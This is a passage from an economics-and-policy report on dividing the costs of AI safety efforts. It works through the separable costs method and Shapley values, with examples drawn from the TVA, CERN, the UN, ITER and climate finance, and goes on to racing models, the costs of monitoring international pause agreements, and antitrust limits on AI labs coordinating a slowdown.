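American engineers faced a similar problem with costs in the 1930s. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency created in 1933, built dams that each served three purposes, improving navigation, controlling floods and generating electricity. According to the *Tennessee Valley Authority Program*, the law that created the agency required it to determine how much of the cost belonged to each purpose.

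Young gives the following costs, based on TVA data:

| Purpose | Cost of a separate system | Cost of adding it to the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | $163.5 million | $45.2 million |
| Flood control | $140.8 million | $33.8 million |
| Power | $250.1 million | $111.0 million |
| Total | $554.4 million | $190.0 million |

A system serving all three purposes cost $412.6 million, which was $142 million less than three separate systems would have cost. But charging each purpose only for the cost it added would have covered less than half of the total.

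The TVA said it divided the rest by judgement. Joseph Ransmeier, who studied the agency in 1942, found that it had used a formula and rounded the results. The formula was a variant of the economist Martin Glaeser's "alternate cost avoided method", which started from what each purpose would have cost on its own. Engineers later refined it into the separable costs method, which Young describes as the main textbook method for dams.

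The division mattered because the more the TVA charged to flood control, the less it had to charge to power. A free-market critic complained in FEE's *The TVA Idea* that by 1947 the agency had charged $153 million to flood control, although it had valued its own contribution to preventing floods at only $36.25 million. This is a problem for any method based only on the cost of separate projects. If flood control was worth only $36 million, nobody would have built a more expensive separate system to provide it, so the dams did not save the full cost of one.

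The engineering paper *Allocation of the Tennessee Valley Authority Projects* (1943) found that even large changes in how the TVA split the common costs had much less effect on each purpose's total. That is true when most of the cost clearly belongs to one purpose or another, but in Young's figures more than half of the cost does not clearly belong to any single purpose.

### A joint AI testing centre

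The same methods can divide the cost of a joint AI testing centre. Suppose countries A, B and C each need one, and any group of them could build one together:

| Members | Cost |
|---|---|
| A alone | £60 million |
| B alone | £40 million |
| C alone | £20 million |
| A and B | £80 million |
| A and C | £70 million |
| B and C | £50 million |
| All three | £90 million |

Three separate centres would cost £120 million, while a joint centre would cost £90 million, saving £30 million. A member's separable cost is the amount it adds to the cost of the full group. For A, this is £40 million, because B and C could build a centre without A for £50 million. It is £20 million for B and £10 million for C. Charging members only their separable costs would raise £70 million, leaving £20 million unpaid.

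The separable costs method divides the unpaid £20 million in proportion to how much each member is still saving compared with paying alone. A would pay £60 million alone and has been charged £40 million so far, so it is still saving £20 million. B is also saving £20 million, and C is saving £10 million. A and B therefore each pay another £8 million, and C pays another £4 million. The final bills are £48 million for A, £28 million for B and £14 million for C.

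For the Shapley value, the countries join in every possible order and pay what they add each time:

| Order of joining | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| C, B, A | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 48.3 | 28.3 | 13.3 |

The two methods differ by less than £1 million for any country.

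Dividing the cost also divides the credit for the saving. Under the separable costs method, A and B each save £12 million compared with building alone, and C saves £6 million, which adds up to the group's total saving of £30 million. If each country instead claimed the amount its membership added to the group's saving, A and B would claim £20 million each and C would claim £10 million, for a total of £50 million.

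### Would anyone do better alone?

A division of costs is stable if no member or smaller group of members could pay less by leaving and building its own centre. Ransmeier proposed this test for the TVA, and game theorists now call the set of divisions that pass it the core.

| Who might leave | Cost on their own | Separable costs bill | Shapley bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £60 million | £48 million | £48.3 million |
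| B | £40 million | £28 million | £28.3 million |
| C | £20 million | £14 million | £13.3 million |
| A and B | £80 million | £76 million | £76.7 million |
| A and C | £70 million | £62 million | £61.7 million |
| B and C | £50 million | £42 million | £41.7 million |

Both methods pass. Equal bills of £30 million would fail, because C can build its own centre for £20 million.

The test also prevents members from subsidising one another. If A and B pay no more than the £80 million they would pay as a pair, C must pay at least £10 million, the amount C adds to the total cost.

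But many divisions are stable. A could pay anything from £40 million, the cost it adds, to £60 million, at which it gets none of the saving. The countries can choose within that range on other grounds, such as ability to pay.

Sometimes no division is stable, even when a joint centre is the cheapest option. Young gives an example in which each member would pay 6 alone, any two would pay 7 together, and all three would pay 11 together. A pair would save money by leaving if its combined bill exceeded 7, so the three bills can total at most 10.5 without giving some pair a reason to leave. That doesn't cover the cost of 11, so the members would need an outside subsidy or a binding agreement to stay.

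Even when a stable division exists, a method can require some funders to pay more than they would on their own. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, compared methods on a water project for 18 Swedish municipalities, combined into six groups. Three neighbouring groups could have supplied themselves together for 27.3 million kronor. To join the full project, they would have paid 29.8 million under the separable costs method and 27.7 million under the Shapley value.

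### When the bill rises

Members usually agree on a method before they know the final cost. Suppose the testing centre ends up costing £96 million instead of £90 million, while the estimates for smaller groups stay the same.

| Method | A | B | C | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable costs | £49.5 million | £29.5 million | £17 million | £79 million |
| Shapley value | £50.3 million | £30.3 million | £15.3 million | £80.7 million |

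The separable costs method is still stable, but C pays half of the overrun, although its share of the original bill was less than a sixth. The Shapley value divides the overrun equally, but A and B would now have paid less for their own £80 million centre.

The separable costs method can lower a member's bill when costs rise. In a version of the TVA example that Young uses, adding $3 million to costs lowers the bill for power by $169,000. Young also proves that, with five or more members, no method can both choose a stable division whenever one exists and never lower a member's bill when the cost of a group it belongs to rises.

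The threat to leave becomes much weaker once construction starts, because nobody can go back to the original alternatives. The contract should therefore include a separate rule for cost overruns. Young and colleagues consider it reasonable to divide overruns in proportion to what each member saves by taking part. In the example, A and B would each pay £2.4 million of the extra £6 million, and C would pay £1.2 million.

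### Agreeing on the separate costs

All these methods depend on the cost of centres that nobody will build. For ten members, the Shapley value and the full stability test need cost estimates for 1,023 possible groups. The separable costs method is more practical because it needs only 21: the full cost, the cost of each member alone and the cost of the full group without each member. But it ignores the other groups, so it can miss a problem like the one in Sweden.

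The Swedish planners divided the cost by population. IIASA's *Sharing Costs Fairly* (1981), a non-specialist summary of the research, concluded that this might be the best workable method because the planners lacked the information for a fairer one. But the group that included Malmö would have paid 34.2 million kronor for a supply it could have built alone for 20.8 million. A simple rule is acceptable if it passes at least a rough version of the stability test.

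Members also have to report their costs honestly. A country that wants a low bill has an incentive to understate what its own centre would cost. If C reports £15 million instead of £20 million and the other figures stay the same, its bill under the separable costs method falls from £14 million to £12.2 million. When the same country defends the scheme to its parliament, it has the opposite incentive, because a higher separate cost makes the saving look larger. The members could require each country to use the same published figure for both purposes, so that exaggerating the saving would also raise its bill.

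### When members disagree about the benefits

For each member, the full version of the separable costs method uses either the cost of a separate centre or the value of the benefits, whichever is lower. It therefore doesn't assume that every member would have built its own centre, which matters for AI testing because some might never have done so.

Suppose A and C value the tests at more than their separate costs, but nobody is sure how much B values them.

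| Value of the tests to B | B's bill |
|---|---|
| £4 billion | £28 million |
| £40 million | £28 million |
| £25 million | £22.9 million |
| Less than £20 million | B should not join |

Benefits to B above £40 million don't affect its bill, because B would never pay more than the £40 million its own centre would cost. The countries can therefore disagree about whether the tests prevent a catastrophe worth £4 billion or £4 trillion and still agree on how to divide the cost. But whether B values the tests at £25 million or £40 million does matter. If B values them at £25 million, it will refuse a bill of £28 million, and A and C will have to pay £70 million for a centre of their own. If B's bill is £22.9 million, A and C pay only £67.1 million between them.

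B knows this, so it has a reason to report £25 million even if the true figure is higher. The economist Theodore Groves studied this problem for a company whose divisions share a service such as computing. In the book that Young edited, he shows that no method can simultaneously divide the exact cost, provide the best amount of the service and give every division a reason to report its needs honestly.

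Sealed bids can reduce the problem. Each country states the most it will pay, and the organiser chooses the group whose bids exceed the cost of serving it by the largest amount. The chosen countries pay their bids and the others get nothing. Bidding usually takes several rounds so that countries can raise or lower their offers. IIASA reports that when officials from the Swedish municipalities tried this, their bids came within a fraction of 1 per cent of a stable division in ten rounds.

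The method works only if the organiser can exclude those who bid too little. A testing centre can do this by sharing its detailed results only with members, but a fund that publishes its safety research can't stop low bidders from using it.

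## How countries and companies divide the burden

Countries that share the cost of a laboratory or a fund rarely calculate Shapley values. They usually adopt a simpler rule, under which members pay equal shares or pay according to what they gain, what they can afford or how much of the risk they cause. Only the rule based on gains requires estimating the costs each member avoids, which may be why governments seldom use it.

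### Four ways to split a bill

Suppose countries A, B and C set up a £100 million fund for AI safety research. They expect it to prevent losses of £100 million in A, £70 million in B and £30 million in C. A has 60 per cent of their combined national income, B has 30 per cent and C has 10 per cent. Companies in A do 90 per cent of the advanced AI development and companies in B do the rest.

| Members pay by | A | B | C | Estimate needed |
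|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | £50 million | £35 million | £15 million | Costs avoided in each country |
| Ability | £60 million | £30 million | £10 million | National income |
| Responsibility | £90 million | £10 million | £0 | Who causes how much of the risk |
| Equal shares | £33.3 million | £33.3 million | £33.3 million | None |

Paying by benefit leaves every member better off whenever the fund as a whole is worth its cost, and nobody subsidises anyone else. Paying by ability charges rich countries more because a given sum is a smaller sacrifice for them, and it relies on published statistics that members can't easily manipulate. Paying by responsibility charges those who create the danger and profit from it. If the bill rises with each new dangerous model, developers also have a reason to build fewer of them. Equal shares suit a small group of similar members who want equal votes,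 and they avoid arguments over how much each member owes.

But a rule that needs no estimate of avoided costs can still fail if it bills a participant for more than the fund saves that participant. C would refuse to pay an equal share of £33.3 million for a benefit of £30 million. If the fund avoided only £110 million of losses, in the same proportions, A would save £55 million and refuse to pay its £60 million bill under the ability rule.

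### What existing schemes do

CERN comes closest to a pure ability-to-pay rule. Each member's contribution is based on its net national income, averaged over several years, so Germany pays about a fifth of the total. Because members still care about what they get back, CERN compares each country's share of supply contracts with its share of the budget and gives some preference to bidders from countries that have received too little.

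The United Nations also starts from national income for its regular budget, but it lowers the bills of poor and indebted countries and sets a maximum and a minimum share. For 2025 to 2027, the United States pays the maximum of 22 per cent, China pays about 20 per cent and the smallest members pay 0.001 per cent. China paid about 15 per cent in the previous three years, so the formula can shift the burden substantially without countries having to debate its principles again. If the same scale applied to a $3 billion AI fund, the United States would owe $660 million, China about $600 million and the smallest members $30,000 each. UN members are legally obliged to pay their shares, though the United States has often paid late.

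ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, has a different rule. The European Union, as host, pays five elevenths of the construction cost. China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States pay one eleventh each, although the American economy is more than ten times the size of South Korea's. Equal shares are easier to accept because every member gets access to all the results, and because members contribute mostly by building parts of the reactor, so much of the money goes to their own companies.

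That arrangement weakens the case for sharing costs to avoid duplication. Europe and South Korea both make sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel, and Europe and Japan both make its largest magnets. Using one supplier for each part might have been cheaper, but fewer members would have learned to make them. A joint AI laboratory that let every country build its own part of the computing system could lose some of its savings in the same way.

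Climate finance is based on both responsibility and ability to pay. The 1992 UN climate convention refers to countries' "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". In 2024, developed countries agreed to take the lead in raising at least $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035, but didn't agree on national shares. When the United States left the Paris climate agreement in January 2026, no formula determined how much of the gap each remaining country should fill.

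Responsibility is hard to measure even for carbon dioxide emissions, which countries have counted for decades. The United States has produced about a quarter of all fossil-fuel emissions since the industrial revolution but only about an eighth of current ones, so its share depends on when the counting starts. AI has no agreed unit of danger. The computing power used for training could substitute, but a bill based on it would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one of the same size.

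### What a computing credit is worth

ITER's members agreed in advance on a credit value for each component contributed in kind, which avoids a common argument over what such contributions are worth. A member earns that credit whatever the component ends up costing it. AI funds that accept computing credits need a similar agreement, because the same computing credits can have at least three different values.

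Suppose a government gives a safety fund £50 million in cash and a cloud company gives it 10 million chip-hours. The company's list price is £6 per chip-hour, but large customers pay a market price of £3. The marginal cost, meaning the extra electricity and staff needed to run chips that would otherwise stand idle, is £1.

| Value used | Company's contribution | Company's share of the fund |
|---|---|---|
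| List price | £60 million | 55% |
| Market price | £30 million | 38% |
| Marginal cost | £10 million | 17% |

The company gives the same chips in every row, but it appears to pay more than half of the total when they are valued at list price and about a sixth when they are valued at marginal cost. If the partners had agreed to pay half each, the company would owe 8.3 million chip-hours at list price and 50 million at marginal cost.

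The company's sacrifice is the marginal cost if the chips would have been idle, or the market price if it has to turn away customers. The benefit to researchers, as with Nvidia's gift, depends on what they would otherwise have bought. List price gives the largest figure to publicize, but it measures neither the sacrifice nor the benefit unless customers pay it.

Market price is usually a reasonable compromise for dividing the burden, because the fund can check it against other suppliers' quotes. The members should also agree when to measure it. If a company promises £30 million of credits at £3 an hour over three years and the market price falls to £2, credits used at the end are worth only two thirds of their stated value. Pledging a fixed number of hours on a named type of chip avoids most of this problem. Credits that expire unused should not count as a contribution.

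### The proposed UN fund

The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) proposes a Global Fund for AI, with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. The fund would help countries with almost no AI capacity get basic skills, data, models and computing power over two to four years. It is intended for development rather than safety, although the report argues that countries with some technical capacity can take a fuller part in setting international rules.

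Governments and philanthropies would provide the core funding according to their "capacity to contribute". The UN's regular budget is also based on ability to pay, but these contributions would be voluntary and no country would have an assigned share.

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set a target of $3 billion for the fund and said this was less than 1 per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. That is true of the few companies with revenue above $300 billion, and it is good evidence that the world can afford the fund. But it doesn't show that the fund is worth $3 billion, since a useless fund of the same size would be just as affordable. To show that, the UN would need to say what the recipient countries would achieve with and without the fund.

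The UN report contains some material for such a baseline. In early 2025, a summit on AI in Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund. Even if that fund reached all 54 African countries, recent announcements might still leave out 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere. Spending in those 48 countries is less likely to displace other money. The report also warns of duplicated administration and competition between funds, and suggests a quarterly forum where donors would compare plans.

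The report lists several voluntary ways to raise money:

- Large technology platforms could donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower one.
- Donors could make binding pledges for many years and sell bonds against them, as they already do for vaccines. This brings money forward but doesn't create more of it. Ten yearly payments of $300 million are worth about $2.4 billion today at an interest rate of 4 per cent.
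- Creditors could cancel a country's debt if it spends an equivalent amount on AI. If the creditor expected to recover only 40 per cent of a $100 million debt, it gives up $40 million, not $100 million.
- Companies could supply computing credits or training "at cost or below market rates" in exchange for access to new markets and talent. A company that gains customers this way is partly investing in its own business, so the fund shouldn't count the whole value as a donation.

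### Why volunteers pay too little

A voluntary fund invites free-riding, which means benefiting from something that others pay for. The economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explained this in their 1966 article "An Economic Theory of Alliances". Their main case was NATO, where larger members tended to spend a larger share of national income on defence. In 1964, the United States spent about 9 per cent and Luxembourg less than 2 per cent.

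The argument doesn't depend on small countries being selfish or large ones generous. Suppose a large country and a small one can fund safety projects that cost £10 million each, and both benefit from every project. They fund the best projects first.

| Project | Value to large country | Value to small country | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | £30 million | £9 million | £39 million |
| Second | £20 million | £6 million | £26 million |
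| Third | £12 million | £3.6 million | £15.6 million |
| Fourth | £8 million | £2.4 million | £10.4 million |

The large country funds the first three projects even if it has to pay for them alone. The small country then has no reason to fund anything, because the next project is worth only £2.4 million to it. The large country pays the whole bill and gets 77 per cent of the benefit. Neither will fund the fourth project, although it is worth more to them together than it costs.

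Olson and Zeckhauser favoured sharing the cost of each additional unit over a moral appeal to the small country, though an appeal might raise some money. If the large country pays £7.7 million of every project and the small one pays £2.3 million, both want all four projects. A single fixed payment from the small country wouldn't have this effect, because the large country would still have to pay the full £10 million for the next project. Members of a joint safety fund should therefore agree on percentages that also apply when the fund grows.

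The theory fits government testing of AI less well. Britain's AI Security Institute has a much bigger budget than its American equivalent, although the American economy is far larger. One explanation is that Britain gets benefits it doesn't have to share, such as early knowledge of new models, skilled staff and influence over international rules. These benefits reduce free-riding, but they also mean Britain might have paid for much of this work without a joint scheme, which lowers the scheme's additionality.

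### Total effort, best effort and weakest member

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes public goods by whose effort determines the result. Cutting carbon emissions depends on the total effort of all countries. Deflecting an asteroid depends on the best single effort, since one successful mission protects everyone. Eradicating a disease depends on the country with the weakest effort, because the disease can spread again from the last country that has it.

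Suppose three countries make efforts of 10, 6 and 2. The table shows how much protection they get and what happens if one of them adds 4 more.

| Protection depends on | At first | Strongest country adds 4 | Weakest country adds 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 18 | 22 | 22 |
| Best single effort | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| Weakest member | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The benefits of safety research depend mostly on a mixture of the total effort and the best single team's effort, because one team's published success helps everyone, but funders can't tell in advance which team will succeed. This is a good reason to pool money and give it to the most promising teams, wherever they are, as the Alignment Project does. It is a poor reason to require every country to build its own laboratory.

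The value of testing a particular model also depends on the best effort, because one thorough test can inform every government. Testing across the whole industry is closer to a weakest-member problem. If five developers submit to excellent tests and a sixth avoids them, the sixth may release the model that causes a disaster. Another £10 million may do more good at the untested company than at the best-tested one, so richer countries may benefit from paying for tests elsewhere. They helped pay for smallpox eradication in a similar way, with international assistance covering about a third of the roughly $300 million cost.

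Restraint in AI development resembles a weakest-member problem because the fastest developer determines how dangerous the most advanced model is, but Barrett treats mutual restraint separately. This makes sense because a country that knows every other country will eradicate smallpox usually wants to finish the job too, while a developer that knows every rival will slow down may be more tempted to speed up and take the lead.

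Countries outside an agreement create the same problem. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement between China and the NATO members to limit training compute. A country that hadn't signed could buy enough chips to catch up. Finke therefore suggests letting members withdraw with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken. This protects members from being overtaken, but it also makes their restraint less certain.

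### When companies restrain themselves

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two competing companies would slow down without government intervention. In their model, safety improves at a steady rate, slower than the fastest possible AI development. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays within what current safety methods can handle. If it goes further, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits. The companies care only about losing those profits and ignore the harm to everyone else.

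The outcome depends on how the danger compares with the gain from racing. In the simplest version, the danger is constant once a company passes the safe level. Suppose profits grow 10 percentage points a year faster if both companies race than if both keep to the safe pace. A company that races gains 20 points a year over keeping to the safe pace, whatever its rival does, because it also takes business from the rival.

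| Yearly danger while racing | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | The companies can't sustain a safe pace, so both race |
| 10 to 20% | Both may race, or both may keep to the safe pace |
| Above 20% | Both can keep to the safe pace, and permanent racing isn't stable |

An 8 per cent chance of disaster each year adds up to about a 55 per cent chance over ten years, yet the companies would still race. This is a strong argument for government involvement, because the costs a company would avoid for itself are too small to justify restraint, even when the public would avoid enormous costs. Companies also act on the danger they perceive, so one that underestimates it may race when it would otherwise have held back.

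In the middle range, both companies would be better off if they both held back. With a danger of 12 per cent and future profits discounted at 25 per cent a year, each company's future profits are worth about 13 per cent more if both keep to the safe pace. But a company that slows down while its rival continues loses its position and avoids the danger only for a while. Each company can keep the other at the safe pace by threatening to resume racing if the other speeds up.

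That threat works only if they find out in time. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that develop models internally and reveal them only at release. In the example above, the safe pace is stable if models stay hidden for up to about 17 months. With longer secrecy, a company can gain enough of a lead to make breaking away worthwhile. If the danger is only 11 per cent, the limit falls to about eight months. Inspectors inside AI companies could therefore be valuable even if they never find a dangerous fault, because they shorten the time a company can race in secret.

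If safety research advances fast enough to raise the safe pace from half to three quarters of full speed, the companies gain half as much from racing and both thresholds in the table fall by half. Mutual restraint then becomes possible at a danger of 8 per cent. Public spending on research could therefore avoid more harm than its technical results alone would suggest, but only if the companies choose restraint, and the model doesn't determine whether they will.

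### What monitoring can cost

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds the cost of checking that countries comply with an agreement. In its scenario, two countries, one six months behind the other, consider pausing capability research for 36 months. Each prefers a joint pause to a race but would gain most by advancing secretly while the other pauses. If monitoring catches a secret advance in time, the other country resumes development and the advantage disappears.

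The agreement can work if the monitoring needed to make cheating unattractive costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, a joint pause is worth 2.5 units to each country before monitoring costs and a race is worth 1, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. The values are illustrative and the units are arbitrary.

Monitoring gets more expensive as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding chips, so a country that starts cheating later would catch up faster. The other side would have less time to respond, so inspectors would have to find violations sooner.

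| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring cost per country | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research, and inspectors can verify it, the pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable, so the agreement can last until month 25.5.

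At the start of the pause, this amount of monitoring would catch only about 32 per cent of secret advances in time, which is just enough to make cheating no better than complying on average. A government that wanted to prevent most violations, rather than just remove the incentive for them, would need to spend more. The result is also sensitive to the follower's compute. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months and no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost.

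Under Gan's condition, how countries divide the cost of monitoring can matter as much as the total. Each country pays for its own share, so the country with less to gain limits how much monitoring can cost before the agreement fails. Suppose monitoring costs 1.2 units per country, and country A gains 3 units from the pause while country B gains 1. B refuses, although their combined gain of 4 exceeds the total cost of 2.4. If A pays 0.4 units of B's share in advance, A still comes out 1.4 units ahead and B comes out 0.2 ahead.

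### What competitors may share

Companies have less freedom than countries to divide a burden, because competition law may forbid the agreement. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most cooperation between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits to competition against its harms. They treat a few kinds of agreement, including plain agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", so companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits.

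Antitrust law usually treats joint research more leniently. PYMNTS's *Competitor Collaborations In the Age of AI* (2026) lists research consortia and pooled computing among the arrangements that can promote competition. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government in advance are liable only for the harm they caused, instead of three times that amount. The law firm Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for agreements about the pace of AI development.

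Earlier government guidelines gave more legal certainty. According to *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) by ITIF, a technology policy think tank, the guidelines from 2000 presumed a research venture lawful if at least three independent rivals could do similar work. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, and ITIF wants that protection restored.

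This test can conflict with fair burden-sharing. Suppose six companies could do one kind of safety research. If three join together, three rivals remain and the presumption applies. If all six join, nobody can free-ride, but no independent rival remains. The joint venture might still be legal, but its lawyers could give less assurance that it is. One answer is to share the cost of publishing tests and safety methods while leaving each company free to do its own research.

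An agreement to slow down is much riskier. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat it as a limit on output and find it illegal without considering the safety benefits. Even under the rule of reason, those benefits might not count. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

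The danger depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead compares three versions of a proposal by Alaga and Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test and others pause work on similar models:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low | Rivals may continue |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Intermediate | One company's failed test still restricts the others |
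| The companies sign a pause agreement with each other | High | A court may find it illegal per se |

Notification, verification and penalties make a pause more credible, but they are also evidence that competitors made a deal. Compensation would probably make the problem worse. If one company loses $2 billion from a delay and another loses $500 million, a payment between them might divide the burden fairly, but it would look like paying a competitor not to compete.

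In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepted that some useful coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson replied that everyone should be suspicious of companies that seek both new regulation and an exemption from competition law. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few large companies should not write the rules for everyone.

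OpenAI doesn't think a waiver is necessary for safety work. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The talks appeared to be about cooperating on safety, not agreeing to slow down. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate implies. OpenAI and Amodei can both be right if companies may share test results freely but need government help before they discuss how fast to develop their models.

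In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's statement that his company wouldn't wait for one. The consumers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, since several companies can support the same idea without one. Even a weak case is expensive to defend, though, so an appraisal of any joint slowdown should count the legal risk as a cost.

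Two proposals are narrower than a general waiver. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed protection for companies that share information about cyber and biological threats or loss of control over AI. In an earlier Lawfare article, Felstead suggested that the antitrust agencies confirm they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Both would make it easier to share the cost of research and testing, but neither would clearly permit a joint slowdown.

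A law that required every leading developer to slow down would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now proposes legislation that includes speed limits on AI's ability to improve itself. Congress would then decide how to divide the burden. Even a uniform speed limit would burden companies unequally, with the most falling on the company that would otherwise have advanced fastest. That company may also be creating the most danger, in which case the unequal burden follows the principle of dividing burdens by responsibility.
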